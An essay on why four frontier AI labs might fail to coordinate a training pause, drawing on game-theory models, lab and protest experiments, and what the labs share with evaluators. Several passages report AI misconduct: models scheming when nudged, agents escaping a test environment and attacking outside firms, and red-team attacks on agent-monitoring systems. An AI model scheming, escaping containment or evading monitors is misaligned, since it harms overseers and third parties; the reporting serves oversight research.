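It therefore matters why the labs' evidence is similar. Sharing only confirmed incidents mostly makes their true alarms coincide, whereas running the same unreliable test also makes their mistakes coincide.

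When a pause requires three labs, the effect reverses. In a safe run, the chance that exactly two of the other three labs have an alarm is 19 percent if false alarms are independent and 9 percent if the labs share them half the time. If true alarms are independent, sharing false alarms raises the value of holding back from 0.25 to 0.28. But if the labs do hold back, needless pauses rise from 8 to 19 percent of safe runs. Each lab considers only the needless pauses that its own choice would cause. When all four get the same false alarm, no single lab's choice determines whether the pause happens, so none has a reason to prevent the mistake.

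### Sharing that also makes labs better informed

When sharing also improves accuracy, it can help or hurt a pause, even one that needs everybody.

If the four labs publish all their results to each other, with the same tests and costs as before, every lab knows how many of the four tests raised an alarm. Two alarms leave the probability of danger at its original 50 percent, three raise it to 84 percent, and four raise it to 97 percent. Because no lab has to guess what the others have seen, none has a reason to depart from a plan in which all of them pause after three or more alarms. Sharing therefore lets these labs sustain a four-lab pause, which they could not do otherwise. Under this plan, they pause before 65 percent of dangerous runs and 8 percent of safe ones.

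For the opposite case, suppose all four labs rely only on one common test and hold back when it raises an alarm. They then commission a second common test of the same quality. If only one of the two tests raises an alarm, the chance of danger is 50 percent, which isn't enough to act on, so the labs now hold back only when both do. As a result, they pause before dangerous runs less often than they did with one test.

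| What every lab sees | Pauses before dangerous runs | Pauses before safe runs | Average gain per lab (success worth 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common test | 70% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Two common tests | 49% | 9% | 1.0 |
| Results of all four labs' own tests | 65% | 8% | 1.5 |

Here the second test lowers participation, as better evidence can in an encouragement environment. But the labs are better off with two tests than with one because they avoid many needless pauses. When false alarms are harmful, the number of labs that pause is a poor measure of whether their information has improved.

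Full sharing does nothing for free-riding, so if a pause needed only three labs, they would still have to settle which one stays out.

### A warning can reveal who is ahead

Evidence that an AI model has a dangerous capability also shows what the model can do, which these examples leave out. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model able to find them.

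In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models this problem with two labs. One lab may have verifiable proof of a hazard and, if it does, decides whether to publish it. Outside defenders use the warning to reduce the risk of an accident. The rival decides whether to speed up its own research. Proof of the hazard makes speeding up less attractive, but it also suggests that the lab that published it is well advanced, which makes catching up more valuable.

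If the second effect is strong enough, the rival speeds up after at least some warnings. Advanced labs have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often, and the labs with the most alarming evidence may well be the least likely to share it. In Ding's numerical example, among labs with proof of danger, 18 percent of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others, and 61 percent of warnings cause the rival to speed up.

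Warnings can still do more good than harm. If a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when that protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. With a large enough outside reward, it may publish even when the danger is greater. In the example, a moderate reward reduces accidents, but a very large one prompts so many warnings, and so much racing in response, that accidents become more likely than if no lab had warned.

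Letting labs confidentially warn only the defenders reduces the problem. In Ding's example, when labs can choose between this channel and a public warning, the share of public warnings that provoke a rival falls from 61 to 8 percent, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. But the channel works by keeping information from the rival, so it can't make the labs' information more similar. For a joint pause, rivals would have to learn about the danger without learning too much about who was ahead.

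### What knowing a rival's progress does to a race

Older models of AI races vary what each competitor knows about capabilities and treat the danger as common knowledge. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team draws a capability at random and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team dislikes a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

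Their formulas give these chances of disaster for four labs:

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Labs know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 0% | 20% | 39% |
| 0 to 1 | ½ | 50% | 68% | 61% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when labs don't know any lab's capability, including their own. If each lab knows only its own capability, weak labs take the risks, and one of them wins only if all the others are weak too. If the labs know everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. Close races are common in the first row, where public knowledge nearly doubles the risk. With less enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

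In this model a lab with the slightest lead wins for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a lead only improves the odds. In its main illustration, with two states and high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are quite decisive. Private knowledge becomes safer once a lead equal to a tenth of the ground a state would lose by being fully safe gives it about a 65 percent chance of winning. When capabilities are public, rivals are reassured if they learn they are far apart and alarmed if they learn they are close. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the reassurance matters more.

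In both models, each competitor chooses only once. If rivals can respond to each other, knowing each other's capabilities also lets a lab see when a competitor has stopped cooperating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race, keep pace with safety, or could do either, depending mainly on how severe the risk is. A restrained pace is harder to sustain if each firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys a product, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The same advantage undid the unanimous pause when *r* was large.

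*Racing to Ruin*, by the same economists, varies how soon a firm learns that its rival has stopped and how much it trusts that the rival is rational, rather than a type that never stops. If firms detect a stop immediately and trust each other fully, they never race past the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. But faster detection doesn't always help. At middling levels of trust, it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, which destroys the equilibrium in which both stop early. Even faster detection can restore that equilibrium.

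Two other models change what the labs have in common instead of what they know about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that all publish their capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so the racing advantage disappears and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. If only one lab holds back, the race in the model does not slow, because the others still gain as much from speeding up.

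Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, vary how closely related the firms' technologies are. The closer they are, the more likely firms are to deploy too early to be first. This makes it harder to tell from labs' behavior how similar evidence affects their willingness to pause. Labs that build similar models probably also see similar signs of danger, so if they fail to pause, the cause could be free-riding on one another's restraint or a stronger incentive to deploy first.

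## Experiments and field studies with people

Manshu Khanna and Bozhang Xia, of Peking University HSBC Business School, directly tested the theory's central prediction in *Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* (2026). In their experiment, members of a group decide whether to report online content that may be harmful. Reporting lowers a member's own payoff. If enough members report harmful content, it is removed and the whole group benefits, including those who didn't report it. A lab deciding whether to join a pause faces the same kind of payoffs.

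### Reporting harmful content

Before deciding, each participant saw an algorithm's signal about whether the content was harmful. Khanna and Xia made group members more likely to see the same signal in some rounds than in others, without changing how often each person's signal was right. They ran separate sessions with low, medium and high thresholds. Before making their own choice, participants also guessed what the others would do and were rewarded for accuracy.

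Khanna and Xia planned 12 sessions, four for each kind of threshold, with a total of 576 participants making up to 20 decisions each. They registered this plan six days after the study's listed start and two months before they posted their results. The registration predicted that similarity would help when the threshold was high and might hurt when it was low, so they are unlikely to have found this pattern by searching the data.

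More similar signals lowered reporting by 17 percentage points when few reports were enough and raised it by 34 points when many were needed. Similarity varied within each session, so each figure compares the same people under more and less similar signals. The comparison between thresholds is weaker because each threshold had only four planned sessions, but ordinary differences between sessions would have to be very large to reverse the sign of the effect.

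Participants' guesses suggest that they responded to similarity for the reason the theory gives. Khanna and Xia trace the reversal to how likely people thought it was that their own choice would decide the outcome. *Pivotal or Popular*, a laboratory experiment by Gee, Kiyawat and colleagues, isolates this motive. The researchers told people whether their donation would decide if a group reached the target for a matching gift, and separately varied how many others had donated. People whose donation was decisive were more than twice as likely to give.

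But Khanna and Xia's participants overestimated their chances of being pivotal at every threshold, and their beliefs responded to similarity as their true chances did only at intermediate thresholds. At easy thresholds, they failed to recognize when their reports had come to matter more, and at near-unanimous ones, they believed their reports mattered when they didn't. Welfare fell in both cases. More participation brought more success and higher welfare only at intermediate thresholds, where beliefs changed in line with the true chances.

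This is bad news for the four labs, because in the earlier example similar evidence helps only a pause that needs all four. Suppose again that the labs see the same evidence half the time. If every lab always acts on its alarms, a lab with an alarm has a 67 percent chance of being pivotal in a dangerous run. If each of the others acts on only four alarms in five, perhaps because its board sometimes overrules the safety team, that chance falls to 0.67 × 0.8³, or 34 percent, which is below the 40 percent a lab needs for pausing to be worthwhile. A lab that assumed its rivals were fully reliable would pause anyway and lose on average.

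When two labs are enough, unreliable rivals have the opposite effect. A lab with an alarm has a 9 percent chance of being pivotal if the others always act on theirs, and a 41 percent chance if they act on only half. Free-riding by some labs therefore gives the rest a reason to act, but only if they notice the free-riding, and Khanna and Xia's results suggest that they may not.

### Public and private information in the laboratory

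Economists have been testing games without free-riding for longer. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups that all saw the true state with groups whose members each saw it with private noise. Theory allows several equilibria when information is public, so behavior should be harder to predict in the groups that all saw the true state.

The working paper *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) describes experiments in which groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona chose between a safe action, which paid 20 or 50, and a risky one. The risky action paid Y, a number between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. A higher Y meant a larger reward and fewer players needed to earn it. At Y = 50, the risky action succeeded if at least 8 of the 15 players chose it in the harder version, or at least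 5 in the easier one. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each player instead saw a private number within 10 of Y.

The table shows the value of Y above which groups typically succeeded, next to two theoretical predictions. A lower value means groups took the risky action successfully more often.

| Version of the game | Y public | Y private | Best equilibrium if Y is public | Equilibrium if Y is private |
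|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe payoff 20, easier | 26.6 | 29.4 | 20 | 32.4 |
| Safe payoff 20, harder | 40.5 | 44.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| Safe payoff 50, easier | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50 | 61.0 |
| Safe payoff 50, harder | 52.8 | 54.7 | 50 | 66.0 |

Public information lowered the cutoff by about 2.5 points, which made success about 3 percentage points more likely. It did not make behavior erratic. In 24 of the 26 runs with public information, a single value of Y cleanly separated failures from successes, and groups with public information differed from one another no more than groups with private information did. So the several equilibria that theory allows after a public report may be less of a problem in practice than in theory. Publishing the evidence would help a little in a pause without free-riding.

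In three of the four versions, the students also took the risky action more readily than the theory of global games predicts, even with private information. When the safe payoff was 50, their behavior was much closer to the best equilibrium than to the cautious one.

That optimism depends on how accurate people's information is. Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, had 202 New York University students play 50 rounds of a similar game in pairs. Acting cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded. When θ was between 0 and 100, acting succeeded only if both partners acted. Some participants knew θ exactly, and others saw it with a typical error of 1, 10 or 20.

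| Typical error in each signal | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | several possible | 21.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 |

These students acted most readily when their signals were most precise, although in theory better signals should have made them more cautious. The average θ was 50, well above the cost, so someone with a vague signal should have relied on that average and acted. Someone with a precise signal near the cutoff knows that the partner's signal is about equally likely to fall on either side of it, which is a reason to hold off. Students with the most precise signals earned an average of 34.5 tokens, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by following the theory. Those with the vaguest signals earned 29.7, compared with 31.4 under the theory.

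Szkup and Trevino then asked another group of participants what they believed. Participants mostly estimated the state θ accurately, but they misjudged what their partner would do. Those with precise signals were too optimistic that the partner would act, and those with vague signals were too pessimistic. They seem to have treated their confidence about the state as confidence about the other person. Similarly, a safety team that is sure a training run is dangerous could be too confident that rival labs will also pause. In a coordination problem without free-riding, that mistake would help the labs coordinate.

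The experiment can't isolate the effect of similarity, because more precise signals are also closer together. With an error of 1, two partners' readings typically differ by about 1.4, and with an error of 20 they differ by about 28. Helland, Iachan and colleagues also changed precision and similarity together, in a game of regime change where theory predicts that more dispersed private information makes people attack more. Their participants became more cautious instead, which the researchers attribute to limited reasoning about how other people reason. In both experiments, people with scattered, imprecise information held back from joint action more than theory predicts, but neither experiment separates the effect of the scatter from that of the imprecision.

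People also make too little of what a public signal reveals about others. In the experiment of Cornand and Heinemann (2013), in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games*, the best action is a weighted average of the true state and what one expects others to do. If *r* is the weight on others, and the public and private signals are equally accurate and are all anyone knows, the equilibrium weight on the public signal is

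$$\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With *r* = ½, a player who ignored the others would give the public signal a weight of one half, while the equilibrium weight is two thirds. Cornand and Heinemann's participants chose weights between these two values. They gave the public signal more weight than the private one, and increased that weight when coordination mattered more, but it stayed below the equilibrium weight. Public reports therefore do have outsized influence in practice, though less than theory predicts.

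Similar private signals can coordinate people even when the signals contain no useful information. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) gave players random signals unrelated to their payoffs. Players learned to follow the signals when these were public and easy to notice. They sometimes also followed signals that were private but highly correlated, although doing so was not an equilibrium. If labs behaved like this, a test they all ran could become a cue for pausing even if it measured danger poorly.

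### When nobody knows how much is enough

In all these games the players knew what success required or could work it out from the state. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg removed that knowledge in experiments about climate change, in which groups try to avoid a catastrophe that strikes if their combined effort falls short of a threshold.

In a simple example with invented numbers, ten players each lose 20 if a catastrophe happens, and each unit of effort lowers the contributor's payoff by 1. If they know that the threshold for preventing it is 100 units and everyone contributes 10, a player who holds back one unit saves 1 but loses 20, so nobody does. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 95 to 105. As the total nears 105, each extra unit lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 to the contributor, so the group can still sustain full protection.

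If the threshold could be anywhere from 80 to 120, each unit contributed lowers the risk by only 2.5 percentage points. That reduction is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the contributor, which is less than the unit costs, so the coordination problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens when the range of possible thresholds is 20 units wide, and a small increase in uncertainty that takes the range past that width is enough to undo cooperation.

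Barrett and Dannenberg found this pattern in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Fear of crossing a known threshold made collective action "virtually assured", while uncertainty about where the threshold lay caused cooperation to collapse. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect. (In the example above, a catastrophe equally likely to cost 10 or 30 gives a player who cares about the average cost the same incentive as one that costs 20.) Their later experiment, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the dividing line itself and found that behavior was highly sensitive to uncertainty on either side of it.

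The players had no private evidence about the danger and all understood that it was real, so making their information more similar would have changed nothing. Labs that agreed completely about a risky run could fail in the same way if they didn't know how much restraint was enough, and most proposals for an AI pause leave that uncertain. Groups cope better when some members signal early that they will contribute and when members share the burden equally.

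Players could also try to learn the threshold. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) models this with simulated populations whose members can buy exact knowledge of it. The knowledge is useful to a player only if contributing is worthwhile at some possible thresholds and not at others, so players gain by buying it only if it costs considerably less than contributing. When buyers share what they learn within their group, cooperation emerges at lower levels of risk. But sharing creates a second free-rider problem, and on networks the knowledge spreads widely while fewer individuals pay for it. Studies of how many labs would have to pause could face the same problem, since each lab would prefer that a rival fund them.

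### Protests in Hong Kong and Russia

Basak and colleagues motivate their theory partly with field studies of protest, where researchers have found both opposing effects. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with university students before a march in Hong Kong's antiauthoritarian movement. They first asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a random subset what other students were really planning, and afterwards they asked who had gone.

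Students who learned that planned turnout for the march was higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned it was lower became more likely to go. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the students treated other people's turnout as a substitute for their own.

In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova tested whether VK, Russia's dominant social network, led people to join the protests of 2011. Cities with many VK users might protest more for other reasons, so the researchers looked at the home cities of students who had attended university with VK's founder, where the network spread early. They compared those cities with the home cities of students who had attended the same university a few years earlier or later. By their original estimates, a 10 percent increase in VK's reach raised the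 probability of a protest by 4.6 percent and the number of protesters by 19 percent. They published a corrigendum in 2023.

Different thresholds could explain the contrast. If the Hong Kong march needed few people relative to the number expected, news of a high turnout would encourage free-riding, and if the Russian protests needed nearly everyone who might come, a shared network would help. But neither team measured how many protesters success required, and it isn't obvious that Hong Kong's goal was easier, since a movement opposing a government backed by Beijing had at least as much to overcome as a protest in a provincial Russian city. The explanation works better if the students only wanted a respectable turnout.

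The studies also looked at different kinds of change. Cantoni and colleagues changed only what students believed about turnout. This is close to what similarity does in the theory, where a worried person comes to think that more of the others are worried too. Enikolopov and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that VK worked mainly by making it easier for people to coordinate, since it did not spread hostility to the government. If anything, support for the government was higher where VK was more common.

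Other field studies follow the same division. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, also changed people's beliefs about turnout, this time before a climate protest, and again found that people treated others' participation as a substitute for their own. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) found that mobile phones helped people in Africa mobilize. The type of intervention therefore predicts the result at least as well as any guess about thresholds, and the threshold explanation of the contrast between Hong Kong and Russia is still a conjecture.

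One Russian result is closer to a test of similarity. Cities where users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests than cities where most people were on the same network. People on one network are more likely to see the same things and to know that others have seen them. But they can also organize more easily, so this comparison also mixes two effects.

The Hong Kong result is also hard to read as evidence about pivotality, because one student's chance of deciding the outcome of a march of many thousands is close to zero, whatever the turnout. A student who reasoned as the theory assumes would hardly react to the news. The students may have overestimated their importance, as Khanna and Xia's participants did, or they may have felt less needed. Canen and Chakraborty (2023) also question what beliefs elicited in protest experiments can reveal about people's incentives. Two people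 with the same best guess at turnout can still differ in how likely they think their own presence is to matter.

Unlike a single protester, one lab among four may well decide the outcome. In that respect, the small-group experiments are a better guide to its behavior than studies of protest.

### Competing companies and AI agents

Some recent experiments are closer to the labs' situation on the surface. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people recruited online took the role of companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development, and they could see each other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

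Participants in the experiment took more risks when they were behind. This doesn't necessarily mean that restraint would break down between real companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a restrained pace is sustained by a plan in which the firm that is behind races to catch up and the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research, so restraint depends on whether the leader waits. The experiment also gave participants no private evidence of danger and did not require a certain number of companies to hold back together, so it can't show whether similar evidence would have helped.

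*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents instead of people. Groups of up to five language models played a coordination game. The joint action paid 4 if enough agents chose it and 0 otherwise, while the safe action always paid 2, so no agent could free-ride. The agents chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. The researchers' program reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them, and only the reversed choices counted for those agents.

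In groups of five that needed three, the game succeeded 97 percent of the time when one agent's choices were reversed and 12 percent of the time when four agents' were. With four reversed, the agents' original choices would still have succeeded 78 percent of the time, so most of the drop came from the reversals themselves. The rest seems to reflect agents losing confidence as the visible record got worse, although Liu and colleagues had no comparable groups of five without reversals.

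This is a reminder that labs could collectively be willing enough to pause and still fail because some of their decisions to stop didn't take effect. We can learn little from it about similarity of evidence, because the agents had no private evidence. Every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. If labs came to rely on similar AI systems for advice, the similarity of their reasoning might matter as much as the similarity of their evidence, and the theory of Basak and colleagues covers only evidence.

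### From students to AI companies

The players in the laboratory studies were mostly students and online recruits with little at stake. Students in Heinemann and colleagues' study earned about 14 to 22 euros, and those in Szkup and Trevino's earned about $30. A frontier AI lab has far more to lose, employs people to analyze its rivals, and repeatedly faces the same few competitors.

Having only four labs should help when their problem is one of coordination. Heinemann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which pairs of players reached the best equilibrium even in unfavorable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after practicing on an easier version. Four labs are closer in number to a pair than to those larger groups. Szkup and Trevino's results for pairs fit this pattern, with over 77 percent of participants choosing the most efficient cutoff when they knew the state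 exactly.

Past dealings could also help. In Heinemann and colleagues' experiment, groups that began with a safe payoff of 50 did better when it later fell to 20 than groups that started at 20. Their cutoff was about five points lower, twice the effect of making information public. At a payoff of 50, the risks worth taking needed fewer people to succeed, and players who had seen their group succeed may have trusted it more afterwards. The labs might likewise build trust by starting with joint steps that need only a few of them. But nobody could free-ride in that game. Where free-riding is possible, a lab could just as easily learn from an early success that the others will manage without it.

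The labs will have much less practice than the students did. In the first round of Heinemann and colleagues' sessions, about 11 of the 15 players followed a sensible cutoff rule, and by the last four rounds at least 13 did. Each player made 160 decisions and learned the true state after every round. A lab may face a serious decision about a joint pause only once or twice. If the pause goes ahead, the lab may never learn whether the run would have been dangerous, so even experience may teach it little about how accurate its own alarms are or how far to trust the other labs' alarms.

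Professional advice should bring a lab closer to the theory in some ways. Heinemann and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely work through more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. A lab's strategists can go further, and they can calculate how likely the lab's choice is to decide whether the pause succeeds. But this could sometimes make a pause harder. Students who overestimate their importance contribute too readily, and a lab that corrected this error might conclude sooner that its rivals could manage without it. In an easy pause, similar evidence might therefore deter labs more than it deterred Khanna and Xia's participants.

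Calculation helps less with the mistake that Szkup and Trevino found, because a lab has no formula for how resolute its rivals are. The students knew one another's payoffs and knew that their choices would take effect. A lab has to guess what a competitor would lose by pausing, whether that competitor's safety staff can persuade its executives, and whether an announced pause has begun. Heinemann and colleagues also forbade their players to talk. Labs can publish evidence and make promises, which could make coordination much easier, but their lawyers may advise against it, and they have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

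The effect sizes should not carry over to the labs. The 17-point fall and 34-point rise depend on the cost of a report, the value of removing the content and the thresholds that Khanna and Xia chose. In the four-lab example, the full reversal appeared only within a narrow range of costs. An experimenter can set the cost, but the labs would have to estimate it and might well disagree.

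## What the laboratories know in common and what each knows alone

No published study appears to measure how similar the laboratories' private assessments of danger are. Measuring this would require each lab's judgment of comparable training runs, recorded before the labs had heard from one another. Documents show only which kinds of evidence reach several labs and which stay inside one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to measuring what the labs know in common and what each knows alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how the lab used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each lab and a public one about all four. In the public report,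 METR concluded that the labs' own AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorized operations but could not make them highly robust.

For a few weeks, one organization held comparable evidence from four labs. It could have reported how closely the evidence matched, but tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Any lab could also have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and those that stayed could redact or anonymize private facts about themselves.

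### Evaluators that work at several labs

Shared evaluators are the most obvious reason the labs' evidence might be similar. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of AI models since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. All 12 were of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but its model evaluations would mostly make the evidence at two labs more similar. A four-lab pause needs more than that, because pairs of labs can agree more often while all four agree less often.

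The laboratories share other evaluators too. In July 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given early versions of its o3 model to outside testers. It named the US and UK government AI safety institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a December 2024 study of six frontier models, several of which proved capable of scheming when strongly nudged, and a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

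An evaluator that works with two labs keeps each lab's evidence from the other. METR (2026) explained that, to protect confidential information, it gives each unreleased model a codename and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its outputs. OpenAI therefore learns what METR found in OpenAI's model, but learns what METR found in Anthropic's only when METR publishes.

The labs share a testing method, so they also share its blind spots. If METR has no test for some danger, it will not warn either lab about it.

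A shared method also helps a lab guess what its rival has found. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Even without the published summaries, either lab could have inferred from its own results that a similar exercise would probably find vulnerabilities in the other's monitoring.

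### What the labs publish and tell each other

Labs release most new models with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Rivals can read these cards, but the tests differ between labs. A November 2025 comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic tested for biological risks but not chemical ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, supplied some of Anthropic's virology tasks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that each included useful details the others left out. So a lab can often see that a rival tested for a danger but can't tell whether its own test would have produced the same result.

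A few measurements cover several labs' models in the same way. For example, METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. OpenAI included this estimate among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. Because METR publishes the results, they are closer to public information than to similar private signals.

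The labs also have a formal agreement to share information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. Information about such advances comes closest to the alarms in the four-lab example. But the announcement described only the kinds of information covered, so it doesn't show whether a member has ever used the agreement to warn others about a training run.

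In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that labs should compare findings because "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone," as VentureBeat quotes it.

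That exchange probably made the two labs' evidence about those models much more similar. But the models were already public, and a lab deciding whether to start a training run needs evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet. Its test results on a rival's last model help only a little in guessing what the rival has seen in its next one.

Labs can learn more from incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked outside firms, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR then published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. If all the labs did so, and each knew the others were doing the same, that would help a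 pause that needed all of them but could hinder one that needed only some.

Shared tests would probably not have alerted the labs to this behavior. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model, whereas the behavior arose much earlier in development. Until OpenAI disclosed the incident, the relevant evidence was in its own records.

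### What stays inside

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best view of what a lab's rivals can't see. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

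The material behind this estimate included training measurements, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. A rival can therefore read the conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

Data on unreleased models can by itself change an estimate of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about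 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also reported that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If a well-informed outsider could be that far from METR's estimate, a rival lab without similar data could be too.

Even when a lab publishes its conclusion, the public version can be less alarming than the private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup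 of 1.97 times.

The published numbers barely differ from the private ones, but they make a borderline reading look calm. In the models with calm, worrying and grave readings, a lab's choice depends on what it expects of the others only if its own reading is worrying. The published version hides the evidence that would matter most to labs in that position.

Anthropic explained that the redactions in November removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This problem seems hard to avoid. If the danger is that AI is speeding up AI research, then evidence of the danger is largely evidence about how to do the research faster. The most alarming evidence may also be the most useful to a competitor, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

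Still, the labs' private evidence may be similar. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, so the other labs may have internal charts that look much like Anthropic's. But similar charts don't help bring about a joint pause if the labs don't know about each other's.

The labs, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to know a fair amount about one another's evidence on released models. They seem to know much less about one another's evidence on unreleased models, which is mainly what the decision to start a training run depends on. For that decision, the columns for independent evidence in the four-lab tables are probably closer to the truth than the columns for labs that see the same evidence half the time. This is an inference from what the labs disclose, and the labs presumably know better.

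### The terms for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access to a lab's internal work is close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced such access for a team from METR. The stated aim was to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own, since some of the evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the main terms.

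OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study the inner workings and behavior of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

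| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who works inside | Six METR employees | Apollo Research (six people), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How long | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| What they can see | Internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| What they can publish | Their findings, with no Anthropic veto | Their findings, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
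| What the company can remove | Material in predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information |

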